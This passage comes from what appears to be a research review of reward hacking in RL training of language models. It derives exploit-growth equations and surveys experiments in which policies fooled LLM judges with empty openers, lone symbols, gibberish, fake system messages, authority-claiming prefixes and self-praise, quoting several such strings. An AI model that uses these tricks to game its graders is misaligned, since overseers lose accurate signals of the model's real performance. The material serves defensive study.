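$$T = \frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right] \approx \frac{1}{\eta\Delta\,p_0}.$$

For an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a thousand, this comes to about 1,013 units of time, where one unit is $1/(\eta\Delta)$. The first stage takes up most of that time.

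| Rise in the exploit's share of outputs | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 905 |
| 1% to 10% | 95 |
| 10% to 50% | 13 |
| 50% to 90% | 13 |

On an ordinary chart, the curve would look flat for about nine tenths of the time to takeover and then rise almost vertically.

The wait for the first reward and the takeover time are both proportional to $1/p$, and Lyu and colleagues measured onset steps that scale with exposure in about the same way. Batch size affects the wait but not the takeover time. A larger batch contains more exploits, but training programs usually average the update over the batch, so each exploit gets less weight.

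The sign of $\Delta$ determines whether the exploit becomes more frequent. An exploit that the evaluator accepts 60% of the time becomes more frequent on prompts where ordinary attempts pass 20% of the time, but less frequent where ordinary attempts pass 64% of the time, even though most uses of the exploit earn reward.

An evaluator can be accurate overall and still leave an exploit with a positive edge. Rad and colleagues define an index $J$, the rate at which the evaluator accepts good outputs minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. In their two-option model, training drives out bad outputs whenever $J$ is above zero, and grading errors only slow this down. But the model assumes the evaluator accepts all bad outputs at the same rate, whereas an exploit is a bad output that passes more often than the policy's usual mistakes. Auditors who measure $J$ on those usual mistakes could find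 it well above zero and miss the exploit.

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) gives another way to derive the $1/p$ timescale. In its model, updates act directly on output probabilities instead of on a logit. If the algorithm weights all prompts equally, the probability $p$ of a rewarded output grows at a rate proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is much faster than with logit updates, and the takeover time depends only on the logarithm of $1/p$. But when successes are rare, a group of $M$ rollouts contains one with probability of only about $Mp$, and a group without one provides no learning signal in GRPO. Growth measured per rollout is therefore proportional to $p^2(1-p)$.

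### What GRPO adds

In a GRPO group of eight where a share $q$ earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean reward is $q$ and the spread, measured as the sample standard deviation, is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. A rewarded rollout then has the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

This value is about 2.5 for a single success among eight. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, the average accepted share was close to 0.2 on the hard problems and 0.64 on the easy ones, which correspond to values of about 1.9 and 0.7. An accepted exploit therefore moves the policy more than two and a half times as far on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

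With very large groups, dividing by the spread would partly offset the handicap of rarity. If the evaluator accepts every exploit and rejects every ordinary attempt, the spread over such a group is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it changes the growth rate to $p^{3/2}(1-p)^{3/2}$, the form Rad and colleagues also obtain for error-free grading. The takeover time is then proportional to $1/\sqrt{p}$, so an exploit a thousand times rarer takes about 32 times as long, rather than a thousand times.

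With groups of eight, this benefit disappears. A lone success gets an advantage of 2.5 whether the exploit's probability is one in a thousand or one in a million, because a group with a single success gives no indication of how rare that success was. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, provide the exact version. They show that GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards climbs an increasing function $h(p)$ of the chance of reward, and that $h$ approaches the arcsine of $\sqrt{p}$ as groups get larger. For a group of $M$, their formula implies that the slope of $h$ tends to $\sqrt{M-1}$ as $p$ goes to zero, if we ignore the small constant that implementations add to the spread. For exploits much rarer than one per group, growth is then

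$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx \eta\sqrt{M-1}\;p^2.$$

The relative growth rate is still proportional to $p$. Groups of eight multiply it by about 2.6, while groups of unlimited size would multiply it by 32 when $p$ is one in a thousand and by 1,000 when $p$ is one in a million.

Heckel and colleagues propose changing the weights so that a group in which every rollout fails still produces an update, which pushes the policy away from what it just tried. On an arithmetic task that Qwen2.5-3B initially solved about 2.5% of the time, their method reached about 80%, compared with 74% for GRPO. The methods performed about equally for the first 150 to 200 steps, so the gain came later in training, from prompts that were still hard. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the policy started at 1.3%, and the researchers had to switch off the signal from all-failure groups for the first 50 to 100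 steps because it dominated the update. They did not study exploits, but when training pushes a policy away from failed attempts, the probability moves to other outputs, which could include exploits.

### What a drift penalty limits

Let $\beta$ be the strength of the KL penalty on drifting away from the starting model $\pi_0$, and $R(y)$ the reward for output $y$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes the standard derivation of the best policy under this penalty. Setting the derivative of average reward minus penalty to zero for every output gives

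$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists know the result as the Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

In the two-option model, the optimum multiplies the exploit's odds by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For the exploit to reach half of all outputs, $\Delta/\beta$ must equal $\ln((1-p_0)/p_0)$, which is about 6.9 for an exploit that starts at one in a thousand and 13.8 for one that starts at one in a million. The second exploit is a thousand times rarer but needs only twice the edge $\Delta$, or half the penalty $\beta$. With an edge of 0.4 and $\beta = 0.04$, the odds grow about 22,000-fold, so the more common exploit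 would end at 96% of outputs and the rarer one at 2%. With the same edge and $\beta = 0.02$, both would end above 99%.

These figures are limits on the final share and contain nothing about timing. Adding the penalty to the growth equation shows how the two fit together:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,p^2(1-p)^2\left[\Delta - \beta\ln\frac{p/(1-p)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}\right].$$

At the start the logarithm is zero, so the penalty has no effect on the first stretch of growth. It matters more as the odds rise, and growth stops at the optimum already calculated, where the bracket reaches zero. With $\beta = 0.02$, an exploit with a propensity of one in a million would make up over 99% of outputs at the optimum. But at 256 rollouts per step and 60% acceptance, the chance that it is rewarded even once in 300 steps is 4.5%.

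The thresholds of 6.9 and 13.8 apply to the usual form of the penalty, which averages the drift over the trained policy's own outputs. The reversed form, which averages it over the starting model's outputs, protects much less against rare exploits. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives a different formula for the optimum under that form. By that formula, with two options, the exploit makes up half of outputs once $\Delta/\beta$ is about 2, however rare it was in the starting model.

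GRPO rescales rewards, so the exploit's edge changes as the exploit spreads. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) handles this with an iteration in which each round reweights the starting model by advantages computed at the previous round's success rate. Training may also miss the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that under a weak penalty, a model can end up repeating a few accepted outputs because that is easier to learn than the full spread of accepted outputs in the formula's optimum.

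### What the two-option model leaves out

The largest omission is generalization between prompts. Lyu and colleagues trained on 2,229 problems at 32 per step, so a 300-step run visits each problem about four times and samples about 34 rollouts for it in total. If learning on one problem never affected another, an exploit with a propensity of one in a thousand would appear on only about one problem in 30 and could not take over within the run. The growth equation allows a takeover because it gives all prompts the same $z$, which amounts to assuming that learning transfers completely.

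In real networks, transfer is partial and sometimes negative. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained models on mathematics problems and tracked the probability they assigned to correct solutions that the starting model had produced on other problems. Updates increasingly lowered this probability as training went on. The models' average accuracy rose, but their pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct, fell below the starting model's after about 300 steps. Such interference could also suppress an exploit on prompts where it has not yet been rewarded.

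When there are more than two options, an exploit that would score highest can lose to a more common rival for a long time. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) includes an example with three options that differ in reward. When the policy started with the best option at 5%, the second-best at 1% and the worst at 94%, it was close to the optimum after 100 iterations. When the best option started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the second-best took over first, and the policy needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape from it. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs problems in which the best option keeps becoming less likely throughout the early phase.

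Honest solutions are one such rival. Rad and colleagues find that among options with equal rewards, the one with the highest initial probability eventually dominates. On a prompt that the policy can already solve reliably, that should usually be the honest solution. On a hard prompt, the policy can only attempt the problem, and most attempts fail, so the two-option model fits better.

The available measurements of early growth fit the equation only loosely. Lyu and colleagues correlated each exploit's early growth in training with its acceptance rate (0.28), its exposure (−0.04) and its propensity (−0.33). The equation allows for the negative correlation with propensity, since a common exploit shrinks fastest when the judge usually rejects it, but the near-zero correlation with exposure doesn't support the equation. A better test would correlate early growth with $p(f-q)$, which governs it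 in the plain two-option model.

### Does training only amplify what is already there?

If $p_0$ is exactly zero, the growth equation keeps it at zero. Davis and Recht similarly write that no refinement of the policy gradient can help if neither the starting model nor the engineer can produce any correct answers. Researchers disagree about how much this constrains real training.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can shrink the set of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts. Trained models do better with one attempt, but their starting models can overtake them when both get many attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Invisible Leash* that on-policy training cannot give any probability to an output that has zero probability under the starting model. They acknowledge that a softmax, the function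 that turns a network's scores into probabilities, never outputs an exact zero, so they also count the solutions each model finds within a large number of samples.

These counts come from comparing a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version of it trained with ProRL, a method for unusually long reinforcement learning runs. With 8,192 attempts per problem on two mathematics benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, the trained model solved 3 problems that the starting model had missed and failed 48 that the starting model had solved. On SimpleQA and SciBench, with 2,048 attempts per problem, it gained 13 and lost 48.

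Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed ProRL, are more optimistic. According to Wu and colleagues, they argue that earlier studies concentrated on fields such as mathematics, where the starting models may already have had too much training. On puzzles that the starting model handled badly, the model trained with ProRL did much better, even when both models had many attempts. Wu and colleagues confirm this for several puzzles, including one type of graph colouring, where the trained model succeeded almost every time and the starting model struggled even with many attempts.

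They suspect that the rare new solutions in mathematics came from the starting model's low-probability outputs, because its average uncertainty per token on those solutions was only slightly higher than the trained model's. This is weak evidence, since a small difference per token compounds over thousands of tokens.

Two other papers give reasons to expect more than sharpening. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves that rewarding only final answers makes correct reasoning more likely, even when it starts out rare, provided correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than faulty reasoning does. By the same logic, training would favour reasoning about the evaluator wherever it makes acceptance more likely, but the policy must first produce such reasoning on its own.

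Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, agree that GRPO makes no progress if the starting model almost never samples a rewarded answer. They add a bonus for rollouts whose internal representations differ from those of others in the group. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the bonus did as well with 80 attempts as a copy trained with GRPO alone did with 256. They did not test exploits, but a bonus for unusual outputs would also reward unusual exploits before the evaluator had accepted any, which could help the model find a working exploit sooner.

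If training only amplifies behaviour the starting model already produces, developers could find most of the dangerous exploits in advance by sampling that model heavily. An exploit with a propensity of one in 100,000 has only an 8% chance of appearing in 8,192 samples, but a 54% chance in a run of 76,800 rollouts. Amplification alone can still do harm, because it can turn a habit seen once in a thousand answers into the usual answer. If training can also make effectively new behaviour common, an exploit could appear that no sample of practical size from the starting model would contain, most likely by way of other exploits that training had rewarded first.

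### Why a late rise can still be steep

Slow discovery delays an exploit's rise but does not make it gradual. In the growth equation without a penalty, an exploit that starts at one in a thousand outputs takes about 905 units of time to reach 1%, and one that starts at one in a million takes about a million units. Both then take another 108 units to reach half of outputs, because the growth rate depends only on the exploit's current share and not on how long it took to get there.

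This makes it hard to interpret a period in which no exploit is detected. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 outputs every 10 steps, which is frequent by most standards, but each check would miss an exploit that appears in 0.1% of outputs about four times in five.

Differences between prompts could make the rise more gradual. If the exploit were much more likely on some prompts than on others and learning transferred poorly, it would become common on different prompts at different times, and its average rate would climb slowly. Strong transfer would make the average climb faster, because learning the exploit on the first prompts would raise its probability on all the others. The steepness of a real curve therefore depends largely on how well learning transfers between prompts, which none of these derivations can predict.

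## Which blind spots are exploited first

An LLM judge usually has several blind spots. A developer with time to fix only one should start with the exploit that collects rewards fastest, which depends as much on how often the policy writes it as on how likely the judge is to accept it. Developers would probably start with the exploit the judge is most likely to accept, even if the policy rarely writes it.

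### What judges accept

Researchers discovered some of the best-known flaws when a training run went wrong. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged a policy's answers by comparing them with reference solutions. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had stopped solving the problems and was writing only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

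They then tried ten such empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, on judges from 2024 and 2025. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and o1 6.0%. The rates also varied widely between responses. General-Verifier, a model fine-tuned to check answers, accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the problems in the MATH benchmark but a full stop on only 1.3%. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote over five verdicts did not reliably help. For Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the average acceptance rate from 12.6% to 40.4%.

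*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, that had been fine-tuned to check mathematics answers. Fine-tuning raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. In reinforcement learning, it graded the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. After about 450 iterations, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's grades for the same policy, because the policy had begun to answer with single symbols such as "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the judge rewarded. The policy did not exploit the model when it was used without the fine-tuning.

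The original model was far from robust, though. Huang and colleagues built 13 kinds of exploit, starting from the two their policy had discovered, and tried them on 471 problems. The original model accepted single symbols 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the fine-tuned model. It accepted gibberish 20.8% of the time, compared with 10.6% for the fine-tuned model. These rates don't explain why the policy exploited only one of the two judges. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model, but they did not measure how often the policies wrote each exploit.

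### Planting exploits at known rates

Lyu and colleagues designed their main experiment to separate the two factors. They took the 13 kinds of exploit from Huang and colleagues and added reasoning openers such as "Thought process:" as a fourteenth. Their policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They used four judges for the main comparison, including the two just described, and held back three others to test whether the results carried over.

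The researchers first measured each judge's acceptance rate for one fixed string of each kind on the same 471 problems. To vary propensity, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with exploit strings. They made three versions of the policy. Each kind of exploit made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third, and the researchers rotated these doses among the kinds. The dose of "{" therefore varied about thirteenfold across versions, while each judge's acceptance rate for it stayed the same. To measure the propensities, they sampled each version 4,000 times on each of two problem sets, one hard and one easy. They recorded every exposure before reinforcement learning began.

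Of the 36 main runs, 33 had planted exploits. Exploitation began in 12 of these, all on hard problems, by the same criterion as before (a rise of at least 5 percentage points at two consecutive evaluations). In all 12, the first exploit to meet this criterion was the one with the highest exposure. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only two, and in five it had neither.

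A judge's acceptance rates are a poor guide to which exploit the policy will use first, but a much better guide to which exploits will set in at all. In the 24 runs with the main judges, an exploit that set in had a higher acceptance rate than one that did not in 93.7% of comparisons, and a higher exposure in 97.4%.

The results may also help explain the puzzle about the two judges. The fine-tuned judge accepts a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original, and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 37%. On hard problems, the same three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. That was the only run in which the original judge's highest exposure passed 1.92 rewarded exploits per step, the lowest exposure at which any exploit set in during the main runs. For the three judges held back for testing, this threshold correctly predicted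 whether exploitation would set in for eight of nine runs.

#### One run by hand

In each of six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two kinds of exploit, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one exploit would win, while acceptance alone or propensity alone predicted the other would.

In one of these runs, the judge was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. One planted exploit was what they call an adversarial prefix, a claim of authority such as "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct." The policy wrote it in 2.13% of outputs, and the judge accepted it on 61% of problems. The other exploit asserts that the answer is correct and promises a proof. The policy wrote this "answer explanation" in only 0.59% of outputs, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. With 256 rollouts per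 step, the exposures are

$$256 \times 0.0213 \times 0.61 \approx 3.3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.0059 \times 0.90 \approx 1.4.$$

So the prefix should win, even though the judge accepts it less often. To predict when, Lyu and colleagues used a line fitted to the first onsets in the 12 main runs, where $x$ is exposure and $t$ is the onset step:

$$\ln t = 5.64 - 1.03 \ln x, \qquad\text{or}\qquad t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}.$$

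For an exposure of 3.33, this predicts that the prefix sets in at step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153. It actually set in at step 60. In all six runs, the onset fell within the predicted window.

| Predicted winner (exposure) | Rival (exposure) | Predicted onset step (90% window) | Observed onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prefix (3.33) | Answer explanation (1.35) | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
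| Adversarial prefix (3.37) | Answer explanation (0.89) | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| "{" (4.33) | "Thought process:" (1.46) | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
| "{" (4.55) | "Thought process:" (1.24) | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Answer explanation (3.23) | Fake system message (1.43) | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Answer explanation (3.66) | Fake system message (1.55) | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

The slope of −1.03 means that halving the exposure roughly doubles the time to onset, as one would expect if every exploit needed the same number of rewarded responses to set in. That number was only roughly constant, ranging from 234 to 804 in the main runs. The fit also leaves out exploits that had not set in by step 300, when the runs ended.

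All six observed onsets came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The winners of these six runs became more common much faster than the winners in the main runs had, so they had collected between 378 and 670 rewards by onset. At its starting rate, the prefix in the worked example would have collected about 200 by step 60. Starting exposure predicted the right winner every time and the onset step to within a factor of about two.

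### When nobody plants the exploits

The three main runs without planted exploits are the best evidence that exploration limited exploitation here. Lyu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the most vulnerable of the seven judges, in these runs, and no exploit set in within 300 steps. The three matching runs with planted exploits used the same judge, problems and training settings, and exploitation set in every time. Both sets of runs had the same blind spots and the same reward for using them, and differed only in the policy's propensity to do so.

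The ordinary policy produced 19 exploits in 174,760 responses. Even if a judge accepted every one, total exposure would be about 70 times lower than for any exploit that set in first. At that exposure, the fitted line gives an onset after roughly 11,000 steps. This extrapolates far outside the measured range, but it suggests that the runs would have had to be much longer to reach onset.

Other policies have collapsed without anyone planting an exploit, including those trained by Zhao and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. The collapse in Huang and colleagues' policy began after about 450 iterations, so a run that ended at 300 would have missed it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes another case in which a policy trained against a judge collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into writing empty responses, and settled into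 this behaviour within about 170 steps. The runs differed only in their random seed, so the split may reflect which runs happened to sample empty responses early on, though seeds affect other parts of training too.

The limit therefore depends heavily on the policy. An empty response is also among the simplest exploits, and a policy can produce one by stopping early. Nobody knows whether exposure would have predicted when these exploits began. That is because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, earlier studies of such flaws measured what judges accept, not how often a policy samples it.

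### Blocking the leading exploit

A developer who knows the most likely exploit can make the grader reject it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this patch by repeating four of their runs with a rule that rejected one kind of exploit. In two runs, they blocked the exploit with the highest acceptance rate, and the policy exploited the same blind spot as before. In the other two, they blocked the exploit that had set in first. A different exploit took its place, and the first onset came only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other.

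Exposure predicted the winner in three of the four runs, while acceptance alone predicted it in none. In the other run, exposure wrongly predicted that the winner would be fake system messages, which tell the judge to approve the answer. The judge accepted these on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs, so the exploit gained the policy almost nothing. The prediction failed because exposure counts an exploit's rewards without comparing them with what an ordinary attempt would earn.

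To include this comparison, Lyu and colleagues also tried a score that weights propensity by the exploit's expected advantage. It too ranked the winner first in all 12 main runs with exploitation, and it separated the exploits that set in from the others slightly better than exposure did. But it also missed the winner of this blocked run, ranking it second.

Patches could be more useful than these short delays suggest. By the fitted line, a patch roughly doubles the time to onset if the next exploit has half the exposure of the blocked one, and increases it about tenfold if the next exploit has a tenth. Lyu and colleagues had planted all 14 kinds, with doses at most about thirteen times apart, so there was usually another exploit with nearly as much exposure. Natural propensities can differ much more, in which case blocking the leading exploit could protect the rest of the run. A developer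 would have to measure the next exploit's exposure to know how much a patch would help.

### Later takeovers

Starting exposure predicts which exploit comes first but not which one the policy ends up with. In four of the six runs with two planted exploits, the exploit predicted to come first had the lower acceptance rate. In three of those four, the other exploit set in 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. These three later exploits had starting exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, below the level that exploits had needed in the main runs.

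This happens because GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group. At the start of the run worked out above, the judge accepted about 21% of the policy's outputs. It accepted the adversarial prefix 61% of the time, 40 percentage points above the average, and the answer explanation 90% of the time, 69 points above. But the policy wrote the prefix more than three times as often, so the prefix gained more overall.

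Once prefixes fill most of a group, the average reward approaches 0.61. Another prefix then gains nothing on average, while an answer explanation still earns 0.29 more than the group's average. Answer explanations will therefore spread if the policy still writes them. In the worked run, they had disappeared from the outputs by then, and the prefix stayed dominant. In the second run with the same pair, they remained in the outputs and set in at step 70, 20 steps after the prefix.

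Lyu and colleagues recorded six runs with a later exploit, including two of the main runs and one of the blocked runs. In all six, the later exploit had a higher acceptance rate than the earlier one. A policy can therefore first learn an exploit that the judge catches fairly often, then move on to one that the judge rarely catches. A developer who patches only the exploit visible when problems first appear could miss the more successful one that would have replaced it.

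### How far the experiment reaches

All these results come from one small policy, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The detectors recognize only the 14 known kinds of exploit, and a larger policy might discover others. In the main runs, planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than one would expect by accident. In the runs with two planted exploits, the share was 3% to 3.8%, which is more realistic but still higher than the 1.2% of hacks in the demonstrations that Khalifa and colleagues collected from o4-mini.

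The 12 main runs with exploitation also started from only three fine-tuned versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. If we count each starting version once and include the six runs with two planted exploits, exposure correctly predicted every winner for all nine versions, propensity for four and acceptance for two. The ranking holds under this stricter count. The timing is less likely to transfer to other training setups, since *SimHack* includes runs in which the same starting policy reached onset at very different steps under different training recipes.

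*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) adds evidence from a different kind of grader, a checker for arithmetic problems that wrongly accepted any answer containing a chosen trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that the policy's true accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the trigger was "python", but levelled off at 64.3% when it was the opening word "Certainly". They attribute the difference to what accompanied each word. The policy could put "Certainly" in front of correct reasoning, while "python" came with faulty code in place of the reasoning. Across many triggers, the damage depended on how often the policy used the trigger before training and on how compatible the accompanying behaviour was with correct answers. The study measured damage rather than which exploit comes first, but the starting frequency matters for both.

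### Biases that go along with good answers

Exploits such as "{" replace the answer, but many real biases reward a feature that a policy can add to a good answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied biases of this kind in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using a testbed called CHERRL. One judge scores each response against a written rubric, and this score stands in for true quality. A second judge looks for one chosen feature, and responses that have it receive a bonus of 0.5.

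The four features were particular words, a tone marked by blessings or warm closing phrases, praise for the response itself, and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, with one feature per run. The second judge adds the bonus whenever it detects the feature, so the acceptance rate is close to 100% by design. Differences in onset should therefore come mainly from how often the policy uses the feature and how using it affects the rest of the score.

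Wang and colleagues define the onset of exploitation as the step at which the average gap between the biased and clean rewards and the feature's share of the highest-scoring outputs both reach their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps from 0.08 to 0.12 and shares from 15% to 30%, and used the most common onset step. Exploitation set in for six of the eight combinations.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step (range over thresholds) |
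|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) |
| VerInstruct | format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) |
| HealthBench | tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) |
| VerInstruct | tone | not reported | none |
| HealthBench | format | not reported | none |

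The odds ratio measures whether a feature is more common in good answers or bad ones. Suppose 100 early responses succeed at the task and 100 fail, and 10 of the successes and 17 of the failures contain self-praise. The odds of self-praise are 10 to 90 among the successes and 17 to 83 among the failures, and dividing the first by the second gives about 0.54. If self-praise were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1. Wang and colleagues calculated the ratio from the first 60 steps and counted a response as a success if its clean score was above 0.5.

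They conclude that policies discover an evaluator's bias sooner when the feature it rewards often appears in good answers. They propose a plausible mechanism. Training reinforces good answers anyway, so a feature that often appears in them becomes more common even without a bonus. When a feature appears mostly in weak answers, the lower clean scores of those answers offset part of its bonus.

The evidence for this is thin. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is about −0.83, but it is based on only six runs and comes largely from the contrast between the two self-praise runs and the other four. Among those four, the correlation is −0.4.

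Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the combinations with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. At both sizes, the order was the reverse of what they predict, although they report that the relationship holds at every bonus size. With a bonus of 0.3, particular words on HealthBench had an odds ratio of 0.79 and set in at step 133, while format on VerInstruct had a higher ratio, 0.88, but set in later, at step 316. If the ratio is calculated from the first 30 steps instead of 60, the order is reversed at all three bonus sizes.

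In the same repeats, raising the reward bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 sped up discovery on HealthBench, where the favoured words reached a 20% share at step 80 instead of step 139. It made almost no difference for the format feature on VerInstruct, which reached 20% at step 171 with the small bonus and step 169 with the large one. With the standard bonus of 0.5, the format feature also reached 20% at step 171, but the official onset of that run is step 301, so the onset of a single run can shift by more than a hundred steps depending on the definition.

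To find out whether some features were too hard to produce, Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B for each one 300 times. It succeeded in 66% of attempts for the format and in at least 95% for the others. The format's lower success rate may explain why it spread slowly after onset. Its share took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, while the other features gained at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset.

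Qwen3-4B never began exploiting the tone bias on VerInstruct, although it produced the tone in 98.67% of attempts when asked. On HealthBench, with the same bonus, it exploited this bias sooner than any other, at step 68. Wang and colleagues suggest that the tone is rare in responses to VerInstruct's prompts, so the policy would have needed much longer to discover that the tone was rewarded. Reassuring phrases come naturally in answers to medical questions, but a policy following instructions on other subjects has little reason to write them unless asked.

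## How difficulty, sample count and prompt order change the onset

Counting the exploits in samples from the starting model helps predict when hacking will begin, but the timing also depends on how hard the prompts are, how many rollouts each prompt gets and what order the prompts come in.

### Rewarding a single word

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect's report on its own experiments, contains the simplest test of how propensity affects timing. The company asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded any story that contained a chosen word, without telling the model. Acceptance was therefore the same in every run, while propensity could vary. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128. Onset here means the step at which half of the stories contain the word.

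| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| "copper" | 0.31% | 45 |
| "ocean" | 0.47% | 44 |
| "midnight" | 1.56% | 18 |
| "forgotten" | 7.81% | 11 |

Words that were more common at the start took over sooner, but the three lowest shares probably come from very few stories. Prime Intellect gives no sample size, but the five shares match 1, 2, 3, 10 and 50 hits in 640 stories, which would be five batches of 128. If so, the 95% interval for the true rate of "Tuesday" runs from about 0.004% to 0.9%, and the intervals for "copper" and "ocean" cover most of the same range. The counts would then be too small to show which of the three words was rarest.

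The words also differ in how well they fit the story. "Copper" fits easily, for example in "copper key", and rewarding it changed little else. To use "Tuesday", the model had to write a different kind of story. Use of "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. This may partly explain why "Tuesday" took longer.

Taken at face value, the figures suggest that onset time grows more slowly than rarity. "Tuesday" was fifty times rarer than "forgotten" but took just over nine times as long. For these starting rates, the plain growth equation predicts a ratio of about 39. The version for very large groups, in which takeover time grows with the square root of rarity, predicts about 8.

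Prime Intellect observed three phases in other runs, which rewarded the word "silver" in short texts about exercise. At first, almost no responses contain the word, so rewards barely vary within a group and training has almost no signal to reinforce. The share of responses containing the word then climbs to about half in roughly 20 steps. After that, the share stays above half, and the variance in reward falls again because nearly every response contains the word.

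In every run where the word took over, the variance peaked within two steps of the halfway point. This is expected because when a share $p$ of responses receive a reward, its variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half. At a share of 10%, the variance is already more than a third of its maximum, so it could serve as an early warning, but developers can only track it for an exploit they already know about.

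### Whether rarity only delays an exploit

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor for hacks", meaning that a low starting rate delays an exploit but does not prevent it. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained on mathematics problems with hints that gave it a loophole. More complex hints slowed the rise in reward considerably, but the reward ended up close to its maximum of 1.0 in every condition.

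In both experiments, the policy could find the exploit many times. Even if training never made "Tuesday" more common than one story in 640, it would appear about 20 times in a run of 12,800 stories. An exploit with a propensity of one in 100,000 would have only a 12% chance of appearing in such a run, and one with a propensity of one in a million would have a 1.3% chance. Prime Intellect did not test exploits this rare.

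The claim could still hold if training continued indefinitely and the exploit did not become rarer. But real runs end, and a policy that learns to do the intended task may produce the exploit less often. The forest prompt also set no other requirements, so there were few ways to raise the reward besides using the rewarded word. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that a rate of a few in a thousand offers little protection when nothing else in the reward competes with the exploit.

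### When the visible task is saturated or out of reach

The texts about exercise did have other requirements. The model had to satisfy up to nine checks, such as writing exactly five sentences, using no commas and including "energy" at least twice. Prime Intellect calculated the reward as

$$(1-w)\times\text{visible score} + w\times\text{hidden score},$$

where the visible score came from the checks, the hidden score depended on whether the text contained "silver", and $w$ set the hidden score's weight. The prompt and the hidden reward stayed the same, while the company changed how it calculated the visible score.

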